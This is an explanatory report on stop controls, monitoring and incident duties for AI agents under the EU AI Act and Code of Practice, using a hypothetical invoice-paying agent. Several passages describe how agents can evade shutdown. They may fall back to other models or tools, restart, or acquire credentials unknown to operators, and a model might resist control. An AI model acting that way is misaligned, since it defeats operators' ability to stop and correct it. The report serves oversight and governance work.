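# Emergency Shutdown of General-Purpose AI Agents: Stop Controls, Monitoring and Incident Reporting under EU Law

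## What an AI agent consists of and who controls its parts

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks by using tools such as browsers, code and payment services, with limited human supervision. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software, screen job applications and process invoices. An emergency shutdown, popularly called a "kill switch", rapidly stops a running agent or its underlying model to end or prevent harm. Stopping an agent is harder than switching off a factory machine because an agent usually runs across several companies' computers, and the company that notices the harm may have no way to shut it down.

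In a hypothetical example, a retailer pays its suppliers using an AI agent that it rents from a software firm. The software firm buys access to the agent's model from an AI laboratory. The agent reads incoming invoices, compares them with the retailer's orders and starts one payment every five seconds, or 720 an hour. It makes payments below a certain limit without human approval. A forged invoice arrives for an amount just under the limit, with a real supplier's name and order number but a fraudster's bank account, and the agent pays it.

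### The parts, and one round of the cycle

The agent is built around a general-purpose AI model, in this case a large language model, which is a trained network that receives text and returns text. The model cannot open a file or make a payment on its own. The software firm therefore runs it inside an ordinary program that can do these things, which developers call scaffolding or a harness. Staes-Polet, in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk for the non-profit The Future Society, likewise defines agents as general-purpose models with scaffolding on top.

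The program connects the model to tools, which are other software such as a PDF reader, a search in the order database or the bank's payment interface. It also holds credentials, the keys and passwords the bank uses to recognise an instruction as the retailer's. It keeps a memory, often just a file of notes, so that information from Monday's work is available on Tuesday. If the program has stored the fraudster's account number there as the supplier's new one, restarting the agent will not remove it.

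These parts work together in a cycle:

1. The program assembles the context, which is everything the model will have in front of it: the software firm's standing instructions, the retailer's rules, a list of the available tools, the text of the invoice and a record of the steps so far. It sends this to the laboratory's servers.
2. The model returns a proposed action, for instance a short structured text that names the payment tool, an amount and an account number.
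3. The program checks the proposal against whatever limits the software firm has built in, and then executes it by sending a payment order to the bank with the retailer's credentials.
4. The bank's reply goes back to the program, which adds it to the context and sends the whole to the model again. The model then proposes the next action or reports that the task is complete.

One invoice takes several such rounds, and the program works on many invoices at the same time. The model usually retains nothing from one round to the next, so the program has to resend the record each time. The model only produces text. Code written by the software firm turns that text into a payment in the third step.

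*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for companies that build agents, lists five features that set agents apart: they plan, call outside tools, carry out intermediate steps without approval for each one, change things in the outside world, and adjust to results. According to the guide, tool use is the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. For anyone trying to stop an agent, its ability to adjust may be the bigger problem, because blocking one action does not stop the agent. If a bank rejects a payment, for example, the program passes the error message to the model, which may propose trying again or using a different payment service.

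### Who sees and controls what

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, assigns duties by role. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, which gives the text as amended in 2026, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. The laboratory is therefore the model provider, the software firm the system provider and the retailer the deployer. The software firm and the retailer are downstream companies because they rely on someone else's model. The user is the person who works with the agent, here a clerk in the retailer's accounts department. The Act's list of definitions has no separate entry for this role.

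One company can hold several roles. A laboratory that sells its own agent is model provider and system provider at once. In the invoice case the roles fall to separate companies, and each has a different part of the picture:

| Party | Controls | Sees | Does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory (model provider) | The model and access to it | The context it receives and the actions the model proposes | Whether an invoice is genuine; what the bank does afterwards, unless the program passes it on |
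| Software firm (system provider) | The program, its limits and its logs | Each round of the cycle, for all its customers | The inside of the model; the retailer's dealings with suppliers |
| Retailer (deployer) | Its bank account, its rules for the agent, the choice to use it | Orders, deliveries, bank statements and whatever the agent's screen displays | Most of the individual rounds |
| Bank (maker of a tool) | Execution of payments | Payment orders | That an agent sent them, or why |

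The laboratory's row applies only when the model runs on servers that the laboratory controls. Some laboratories publish their models for anyone to download, and if the software firm runs a downloaded copy on its own machines, the laboratory cannot monitor or stop it.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call this the "many-hands problem": responsibility, control and knowledge lie in different places, and no participant has a complete view of the risk. They argue that a laboratory cannot fully foresee risks that arise only when its model is used in a particular program with particular tools. The downstream companies know that setting better but depend on the laboratory for information about the model. Makers of tools are often neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act affects them mainly through other companies' contracts, though a bank, for example,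 has many duties under other laws. *Regulating AI Agents* is a legal analysis and contains no count of incidents, but this point hardly depends on one, because the split follows from who runs which computer.

In the case of the forged invoice, the clerk is probably the first person able to recognise the fraud, when the real supplier asks where its money is. The software firm's logs show an invoice that matched an order and a payment that the bank accepted, and the laboratory's records show much the same. So the retailer learns of the fraud first, but the software firm runs the program. If the clerk needs ten minutes to reach somebody there who can halt the agent, another 120 payments go out. Most of them are presumably genuine, but nobody yet knows which. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that downstream companies need technical means to monitor an agent and override its actions, because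 formal responsibility is of little practical use without them.

### What counts as an emergency shutdown

The idea of emergency shutdown comes from industrial safety, where refineries and chemical plants have automatic systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. In *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) describe emergency shutdown systems as ways of rapidly stopping processes "believed to be contributing" to an ongoing harmful event. A shutdown can therefore be triggered on suspicion, without proof. They also point out that the "intervention owner", whoever has technical control of a switch, may not be the technology's developer, and that a switch can be narrow or broad. In the invoice case, a narrow shutdown would end only the session that handled the forgery. A broader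 one would halt the retailer's whole agent. The broadest would cut off all the laboratory's customers from the model, including those with no connection to the retailer.

Several other measures resemble a shutdown. In a refusal, the model declines to propose a particular action, but the program keeps running and moves on to the next invoice five seconds later. A pause suspends the work and keeps everything in place for it to resume, typically while a person approves a step. A pause may be a sensible first stage of a shutdown, but it does little to stop the fraudster if the program resumes by itself after a minute.

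A user ban closes the account of a person or company that has misused a service. In this case nobody is suitable to ban, because the clerk did nothing wrong and the fraudster has no account with the laboratory or the software firm. A ban may also block new sessions but let existing ones continue, depending on how a company builds it.

A market recall is a legal measure against a product. Article 3 defines the recall of an AI system as any measure that aims to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use after it has reached deployers. "Withdrawal" means preventing a system in the supply chain from being offered on the market. An emergency shutdown stops a running process, and it may be over within an hour while the product remains lawfully on sale. When an agent runs on its provider's servers, however, disabling its use for every deployer and shutting it down everywhere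 may be the same technical act.

### Where agents fall in EU law

EU law has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of explicitly preliminary official answers, places them under two existing definitions. An AI system is, roughly, a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many different systems. A model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent runs on another company's model, the law regulates the model and the system separately, each with its own rules and its own responsible company.

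The rules for AI systems depend mostly on how a system is used. A system is high-risk if its use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, brings it under the Act's strictest system rules. Nannini and colleagues place invoice-paying agents outside that class unless they assess creditworthiness, so the example agent does not need the stop function that the Act requires of high-risk systems. The high-risk rules do not apply yet in any case. They start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The European Commission cites an estimate, made when it was preparing the Act, that 85% of AI systems would have no duties under the Act.

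The position would change if the software firm sold a general office agent instead of one for invoices. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses consistently across its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A bare disclaimer is not enough where such uses remain feasible and foreseeable. The retailer would itself become the provider of a high-risk system if it used the invoice agent to judge which customers deserve credit.

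The rules for models depend on capability. All providers of general-purpose AI models have duties on documentation and copyright. Providers of systemic-risk models, the most capable class, must also evaluate and adversarially test their models, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on numbers with a decimal point). The Commission can also designate a model, and the model's autonomy and use of tools can sway that decision. The people who drafted the relevant part of the Code of Practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

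According to Commission guidelines that Nannini and colleagues describe, a software firm that adapts a model to its needs becomes a model provider only if the extra training takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The guidelines do not bind the courts.

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

A laboratory has some choice in how it meets its duties. One way is to follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last concerns emergency shutdown, and it applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. It requires them to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation.

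The Code is voluntary. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following it brings a presumption of conformity with the Act. Nannini and colleagues more cautiously call it an indicative pathway, which seems closer to the Commission's own wording that signatories "can show they comply" by adhering to it. The duties are binding whether or not a provider follows the Code. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models.

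The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 22 companies that have signed the safety and security chapter. Twenty-one signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only this chapter and must meet its transparency and copyright duties by other means. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, are not on the list, although Nannini and colleagues count Meta, DeepSeek and Qwen among the main suppliers of models for agents. Meta announced before the first signatures that it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Signatories may withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

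In the invoice example, the laboratory's model is above the 10<sup>25</sup> line and the laboratory has signed the safety and security chapter. That does little for the software firm's own compliance, because a model provider's compliance work does not extend to a downstream company's agent, as AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* points out. The software firm and the retailer could not sign the Code themselves, because it is open only to providers of general-purpose AI models.

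## What EU law requires about stopping an agent

No provision of EU law expressly requires a model provider to give downstream companies a shutdown function. The AI Act requires a stop function only in high-risk systems. That duty falls on the system provider and will not apply before December 2027. The Code of Practice mentions tools for other companies, but only as an example of what a signatory might offer. A lawyer could still argue that several provisions, read together, create a narrower duty, and the argument is fairly good for one type of agent.

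The invoice agent is not high-risk, so most of the rules for AI systems do not apply to it. They would apply if the software firm added a function that scored the creditworthiness of the retailer's private customers, and that version of the agent is the easiest example to follow of what the rules require.

### The stop button and the duty to use it

Under Article 14(4)(e), the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law has dealt with halting everything from escalators to AI agents, the software firm must build the function, assess it in the technical documentation before selling the system, and describe it in the instructions for use. The retailer assigns the staff who may press the button. Under a recital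 in the Act's explanatory preamble, the system should also not be able to override its built-in constraints. The Act does not define a safe state, and an agent halfway through a batch of payments may not have one.

The duty to use the stop button comes from Article 26(5) and falls on the deployer, here the retailer. The retailer must monitor the agent on the basis of the software firm's instructions. If it has reason to think that the agent may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow those instructions, it must suspend use of the agent and inform the software firm and the national market surveillance authority. For example, it might have to do so if it notices that the agent refuses credit to nearly everyone with a foreign surname.

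Perez criticises this arrangement. The provider writes the instructions, and the deployer has no independent way to find the risks that remain when it follows them. The deployer also judges for itself whether it has seen enough to act. Suspension covers only the retailer's own use, so the software firm's other customers continue using the agent.

Article 20 separately requires the software firm to take corrective action if its system does not conform to the Act. This may include disabling, withdrawing or recalling the system. The firm must also inform its distributors and deployers. Because it also runs the program, it is the only company in the chain with both a duty and the means to stop this agent for every customer.

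Perez describes the result as a chain of notifications. The Act specifies who must notify whom, but it does not specify who must halt which part first or require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. The retailer could send every required notice and suspend its use of the agent by telling the accounts department not to open the agent's screen, while the program kept working through the inbox.

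### When the duty exceeds the means

One of Perez's main findings about the Act is that a deployer may have to suspend a system without the information to know when to do so or the technical means to halt the parts that other firms control. Article 25 can make this mismatch between duty and ability worse. Under that article, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

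The retailer would become a provider if it used the ordinary invoice agent to decide which customers may buy on credit. It would then have to provide the stop function for a program it did not write and that runs on someone else's computers. The software firm, which could halt the program in seconds, would no longer be the provider of that system.

The software firm would still have to cooperate. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and specified that cooperation includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, for instance for testing. The list does not include a live control for halting the agent. It is not exhaustive, so the retailer could ask for one, but the wording mainly concerns the documents and tests that a system needs before sale. The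 software firm would not have to provide any of this if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system.

### What authorities can order

Articles 79 to 83 set out the national authorities' powers. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act must require the company responsible to make it comply, withdraw it or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which may not exceed fifteen working days, and must act itself if the company does not. Article 80 covers systems that a provider has wrongly treated as outside the high-risk class. Under Article 81, if the Commission finds one country's measure against a non-compliant system justified, every member state must restrict the system. Under Article 82, if a high-risk system complies with the Act but is still dangerous, the authority must require measures that remove the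 danger. Article 83 covers persistent formal faults, such as a missing CE marking (the label that declares conformity with EU product rules).

No authority can press an agent's stop button. Perez notes that these powers concern a system's presence on the market and apply to a running system only because the Act defines recall to include disabling its use. They are also slow by software standards. Fifteen working days is three weeks, and in that time an agent making 720 payments an hour without a break would make more than 360,000.

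Which authority supervises an agent depends on whether the agent's provider also developed the model. In the invoice case, a national authority supervises the software firm and the retailer, and the AI Office supervises the laboratory. If the laboratory sold its own invoice agent, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the agent. The European Union's Omnibus gives the Office exclusive competence over systems whose provider also developed the model, with exceptions that include critical infrastructure, the administration of justice and products under other EU safety laws. For the systems it covers, the Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority and can order corrective action and impose daily penalties on a company that refuses. But when a national authority asks the Office to step in, the Office has up to four months to decide whether to do so.

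The Commission holds the main power over models. Under Article 93(1)(c), it can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although this is called a request, a provider that does not comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power is a crude way to stop one agent, because withdrawing the laboratory's model would halt the invoice agent and every other product that runs on the model. Article 93 does not oblige the laboratory to have a more precise method available.

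### What the Code of Practice adds

Measure 4.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* comes closest to requiring a stop. It relies on a test in Measure 4.1, under which the signatory defines measurable tiers for each systemic risk based on what its model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. The signatory explains which tiers it considers acceptable and adds a safety margin, partly in case someone circumvents or switches off safeguards. Under Measure 4.2, the signatory may proceed with a model only if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if it foresees that they soon won't be, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

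Measure 4.2 sets no deadline and lets the signatory decide whether its own risks are acceptable. It governs whether a model should be on sale, so the signatory could comply fully without being able to halt an individual customer's agent on demand.

Measure 5.1 is about safeguards, and its wording needs a close reading. The binding part is one sentence: signatories will implement safety mitigations that are appropriate, including sufficiently robust against people who try to defeat them. Eight examples follow, among them filtering a model's inputs and outputs and training it to refuse certain requests. Two of the eight matter here:

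- "offering tools for other actors to use" in reducing the model's systemic risks
- techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents, such as ways of identifying models, specialised communication protocols, or tools for monitoring incidents

A shutdown function for downstream companies would fit the entry on tools very well. It fits the entry on ecosystems less well, since the techniques named there would help people recognise an agent and see what it is doing, which comes before stopping it. Neither entry mentions stopping, and both are optional. Under the Code's glossary, a list introduced by "including" is a minimum, but Measure 5.1 introduces its list with "Examples of safety mitigations are" and puts "and/or" before the last item. A signatory can therefore satisfy the measure with other appropriate safeguards.

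Appendix 1.4 explicitly mentions shutdown in its list of risks that every signatory must assess. It defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Signatories must set tiers for this risk and may not use another kind of criterion instead. According to Perez, the Code and Article 14 are the only parts of the EU framework that require someone to design in the ability to stop. The definition of loss of control does not specify which humans must have this ability, so if a laboratory's own engineers can reliably shut down the model, the laboratory has a good argument that control exists, even if no customer can stop anything.

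The Code also carries less legal weight than Gardhouse and colleagues supposed. A recital in the EU's Omnibus now states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", though providers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The Commission must also take the Code's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

### Deriving a duty for the model provider

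Any duty on the laboratory to give its customers a shutdown function has to be inferred, and the best starting point is Article 25(4). It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs "to fully comply" with the Act. The Omnibus added suppliers of an "AI model" to the text, so it now clearly covers laboratories. The Omnibus also made a breach punishable by a fine, with a maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover according to Eduverse's legal reference page, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

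The software firm must comply with Article 14, which requires a working stop function, so if that function cannot work without the laboratory's help, the written agreement has to secure that help. Perez reads Article 25(4) more narrowly, as a rule about compliance that does not cover what the parties owe each other when a system must be stopped. Both readings can be right. The agreement would have to give the software firm whatever it needs to build the stop function, but the laboratory would still have no duty under the article to answer an emergency call.

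The strength of the argument from Article 25(4) depends largely on whether the software firm needs the laboratory's help to stop the agent. In the invoice case it probably does not, because the program runs on the firm's own servers and the firm can build a button that stops the program from sending requests to the model or payment orders to the bank. If the laboratory also hosts the program, as part of a ready-made service for running agents, the firm can halt its own product only through a control that the laboratory provides, and the argument becomes fairly strong. Even then, it helps only the provider of a high-risk system. A deployer has no claim under Article 25(4), and neither does anyone involved with an ordinary invoice agent.

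Articles 53 and 55, which set out the duties of model providers, require less. Article 53 requires a laboratory to give companies that build on its model the documentation they need to understand it and to meet their own obligations. If the laboratory has a shutdown function, the documentation should presumably explain it, but Article 53 does not require the laboratory to build one.

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not prescribe how. A shutdown function could arguably be required here too, because the Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating such risks. If a provider concluded that its model could resist or evade control inside other companies' agents, and that the provider itself could not react fast enough, giving those companies a shutdown function might be necessary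 and therefore required. The Code gives this argument some support, since signatories recognise that they should consider the software into which others may build their model, and that cooperation with downstream providers is important. But the provider makes the assessment and could choose another safeguard. The argument also applies only to systemic risks, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, so it would not cover a single forged invoice.

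### Which duties apply now

The Omnibus postponed the duties on companies that build or use high-risk systems but did not change the rules for models. The reason given in its recitals is that technical standards and the national bodies that would assess compliance were not ready on time. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the Act's amended timetable, lists the new dates. The position in December 2026 is as follows.

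| Provision | Who must or may act | What it provides | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(e) | System provider | Build in a stop function | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 20 | System provider | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 25(4) | System provider and its suppliers, including model providers | Agree in writing on access and assistance | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
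| Article 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor, and suspend use if there is a risk | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Articles 79 to 83 | Market surveillance authority | Order correction, withdrawal or recall of a system | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 93(1)(c) | Commission | Require restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 53 and 55 | Model provider | Document the model; for systemic-risk models, also mitigate risks | 2 August 2025 |
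| Code Measures 4.2 and 5.1 | Signatories | Withdraw or recall if risk is unacceptable; implement safeguards | Voluntary |

The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, stresses that the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act, so authorities have had their powers over systems since August. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part, and until they apply, authorities can use Articles 82 and 83 against hardly any systems.

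A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption applies to the type of system, so if the software firm sells the credit-scoring agent to one customer in November 2027, it can go on selling the same design in 2028 without a stop button. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Software firms often replace the model underneath an agent, so how long the exemption lasts will often depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change in design.

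For the ordinary invoice agent, which is outside the high-risk class, the dates make no difference.

### How EU law compares with other rules

These provisions are thin, but they go further than most instruments for governing AI. Perez surveyed forty such instruments, including statutes, international principles, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. Only seven contain any binding stop requirement, whether a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, or a duty to build in the ability to stop. They are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

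The proportion understates how common stop requirements are, partly because Perez counts thirteen American statutes on companion chatbots separately, although they all address the same problem and none contains a stop requirement. If they were counted as one, the proportion would be seven out of twenty-eight. Perez also excludes laws on existing activities that now involve AI, such as traffic codes, some of which let an authority take a vehicle off the road.

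Of the seven, only the laws of the EU, Korea and Vietnam provide for stopping a system while it is running. The others mostly provide for suspending a service or ending a customer's right to use it. California's act, for instance, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require a company to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. Vietnam's authorities can demand a suspension after a serious incident. The EU leaves it to private companies to stop a running system, but it is the only one of the seven with a binding provision aimed at general-purpose models themselves, Article 93(1)(c).

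In their own policies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each promise to delay or withhold a model in certain circumstances, but Perez found no commitment in any of them to be able to interrupt a model already in use. Bills in California and the US Congress would have required that ability, but none has become law.

### Who should have to provide the function

The case for asking more of model providers draws on *Regulating AI Agents*, two of whose three authors are based at The Future Society. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release and each company's role is clearly separate. Agents fit neither assumption, and they widen the gap between what a laboratory knows about its model and what its customers know. The Act's usual remedy is to make providers disclose information, which Gardhouse and colleagues consider inadequate when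 responsibility is spread over many companies. If they are right that downstream companies need the technical means to override an agent, the laboratory has to build those means for anything that runs on its servers, because nobody else can.

Perez reaches a similar conclusion by a different method, proposing that the law should require every party that controls part of an agent to maintain the ability to stop it. The evidence comes from 1,213 recorded AI incidents, which two language models classified under Perez's rules. In 35 incidents involving agentic systems, nobody stopped the system, but a stop would have been possible if a missing element had been in place. That element was a technical means of stopping the system in 30 incidents and the legal authority to do so in the other five. These figures give only limited support for a duty to build stop controls, because 23 of the 30 incidents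 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents.

One argument for leaving the duty with the companies that deploy agents is that banks, hospitals and airlines run into an AI system's failures before its maker does, much as the retailer's clerk does with the forged invoice. The AI Act mostly regulates by use because the same model may be harmless in one office and dangerous in another. A laboratory responsible for every agent would probably also stop too many, cutting off whole accounts to avoid blame. It also couldn't stop agents running on a model it had published for download.

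These are good reasons for letting the deployer decide when to stop an agent, but weaker reasons for making it supply the means. Perez compares AI with aviation, where the airline does not build its aircraft either. But an airline has its own engineers and flight data and can rely on an independent investigator, whereas a company that deploys an AI model cannot inspect it and has to rely on the provider's account. It seems sensible for the deployer to decide when to stop the agent and for whoever runs each part to build the control for that part. From December 2027, EU law will require roughly this division between the software firm and the retailer if the agent is high-risk. Contracts determine the division between the laboratory and the software firm, and between all parties when the agent is not high-risk.

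## Where a running agent can be stopped

No single switch reliably stops an agent that runs on several companies' computers. To stop the invoice agent, someone has to block its payment credential and someone has to stop its program. Cutting off the model is a useful backup but unreliable on its own, because the program can still carry out actions the model has already proposed. Controls built into processors are still mostly proposals, and cutting the electricity takes much longer than one might expect.

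Perez identifies six places where an agent can be stopped: the model's output, the interfaces to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. The list is not exhaustive, and its order is not a shutdown sequence. The agent's credentials and the channels through which agents communicate also matter in practice. The speeds below are rough estimates that assume the company in control has already built the means to stop the agent and has someone on duty.

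| Place | Who controls it | What a halt achieves | What keeps running | Speed | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | Laboratory | No new proposals for the chosen session or customer | The program; actions already proposed | Seconds to a minute | Nobody, if the laboratory can single out the session |
| Interfaces to tools | Usually the deployer; here the software firm | The program loses one tool | The program, which may retry or use another tool | Seconds | Little, if the block covers one customer |
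| Program's server | Software firm or its cloud company | The agent's cycle ends | Orders already at the bank; any copy elsewhere | Seconds to minutes | Other customers on the same server |
| Model's servers | Laboratory | The model answers nobody | Every customer's program; actions already proposed | Minutes | All customers of that model |
| Processors | Chip maker or regulator, under current proposals | Computation stops when authorisation runs out | Anything on other chips | Up to days | Everyone whose work runs on those chips |
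| Power supply | Data centre operator or electricity company | The equipment stops once backup power is off too | Copies elsewhere; completed actions | Minutes on site, much longer by legal order | Everyone in the data centre, possibly the grid |
| Credentials | Whoever issued them; here the bank | The service refuses new instructions | The program and the model; orders already accepted | Seconds, or up to an hour for some temporary credentials | Other software using the same credential |
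| Channels between agents | Whoever runs the shared storage or messaging | Agents cannot pass on work | Each agent separately | Seconds to minutes | Other software using the same storage |

### Stopping the model

A laboratory can stop the model's output for one session or one customer, or it can stop its servers from answering any customer. In both cases, the software firm's program keeps running.

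The invoice agent works on many invoices at once, so when the halt takes effect, the program may have received several payment proposals that it has not yet executed. It still sends those to the bank. Its next requests to the model fail. Depending on how the software firm wrote it, the program may then wait, retry every few seconds or switch to another laboratory's model. Firms build in these fallbacks to survive outages, and a program may respond to a deliberate shutdown in the same way.

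OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that OpenAI uses to track and stop jobs on its own research computers. Model output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the system works. A monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to be stopped. When that job next requests output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The delay comes from a cache, which temporarily stores earlier permission checks. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs Control Room covers.

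An agent that makes one payment every five seconds would make seven more payments in 35 seconds. That would be an excellent result for the retailer, but Control Room covers research jobs, not customers' agents. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says that its service for outside customers is more centralised and already has controls for taking models offline. Refusing everything when the control system fails would also be more disruptive in a commercial service. A research laboratory would lose some hours of experiments, whereas the same fault in a service for outside customers could stop thousands of unrelated agents.

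A downstream company can itself block its agents' access to models if all their requests pass through a gateway, a checkpoint between the company's programs and the models they use. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike now sells such a switch, while controls for employees' computers, cloud services, identities, applications and browsers are still in development. CrowdStrike (2026) describes control over model access as a foundation for coordinated containment of agents. For now, a company that buys the product can cut off an agent's access to its model but needs other means to stop the agent's program.

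### Stopping the program and its tools

Cutting off a tool is narrower than stopping the program, but Perez notes that the program may retry, use a different tool or send the task through another channel. If the software firm blocks the payment tool but leaves the agent's email account active, the model could propose a message asking the clerk to pay the forged invoice by hand. The clerk might well pay it, since the request comes from the company's own system.

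Stopping the program's server prevents the program from sending more requests to the model or orders to the bank. Perez points out that the program is conventional software, so conventional measures will stop it whatever text the model produces, including a refusal to shut down.

This halt can still fail. Hosting systems often restart a stopped program automatically, as they would after a crash, so the software firm must also switch off the automatic restart. Someone could also start a copy on another server. An agent usually consists of several programs, including an orchestrator that directs the model and connectors that link it to each tool. If the payment connector runs separately and has its own queue of orders, it may continue making payments after the orchestrator has stopped. If the retailer shares the server with other customers, the firm needs a way to stop the retailer's agent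 without stopping theirs.

### Blocking the payment credential

Blocking the payment credential is the only stop the retailer can arrange without the software firm or the laboratory. The retailer owns the account, and the bank decides which instructions to accept. If the clerk blocks the credential through the bank's website in two minutes, 24 payments go out first, compared with 120 if the clerk spends ten minutes trying to reach the software firm. The block also works against a restarted program or a copy on another server, because no copy can make payments unless the bank recognises it.

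The program itself keeps reading invoices, sending payment orders and receiving rejections, and it may save the rejected orders for later. If the retailer restores the credential without clearing that queue, the agent could pay the whole backlog at once, including any further forged invoices. It can also still access the order database and email.

Some services check the main credential only when they issue a temporary one, which may then work for an hour without another check. The agent could make 720 payments in that hour, so the bank has to cancel the temporary credentials as well.

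The method also depends on knowing which credentials the agent has. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper on emergency powers in the United States, reports signs from testing that agents have acquired and used credentials and accounts unknown to their operators. This problem might arise with an agent that has a web browser and a company card, but it should not arise with an invoice agent that has access to one bank account and no means of opening others.

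### Which combination works

For the ordinary invoice agent, blocking the payment credential and stopping the program are together enough to end new payments and all other new activity. Blocking the credential protects the account if the program restarts, and stopping the program keeps it from building up a queue, sending emails or changing records. Which to do first, and how to handle half-finished work, depends on the state of the payments.

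The laboratory can provide a third layer by refusing requests made with the retailer's or the software firm's model credential. This helps if the software firm is unreachable or if a copy of the program is running somewhere unknown. To block only the retailer, the laboratory must be able to tell its requests from those of the firm's other customers. If they all use the same credential, the laboratory cannot block the retailer without blocking all the firm's other customers.

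None of these measures affects payment orders that the bank has already accepted, and only the bank can hold those orders, if it still has time. Perez calls such outside effects a "blind spot" because no halt at any of the six sites undoes them.

Some commercial products combine several ways to stop an agent. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios reports no test results. The combination is sensible, but it can cover only credentials the product has on record and systems it can reach.

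Combining measures across companies also requires their cooperation. Perez compares this with the response to the Conficker worm, a self-spreading program that appeared in 2008. Antivirus companies, internet domain registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but a participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". The retailer has a similar problem if the software firm does not respond.

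### Choosing the least disruptive halt

Feldgoise and colleagues, in their Georgetown explainer, use "intervention levels" that range from hardware and physical infrastructure to software and communications. These overlap with Perez's sites but include the network more explicitly. Each level allows both narrow and broad actions. For example, a network operator can block one internet address or disconnect many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the entire building.

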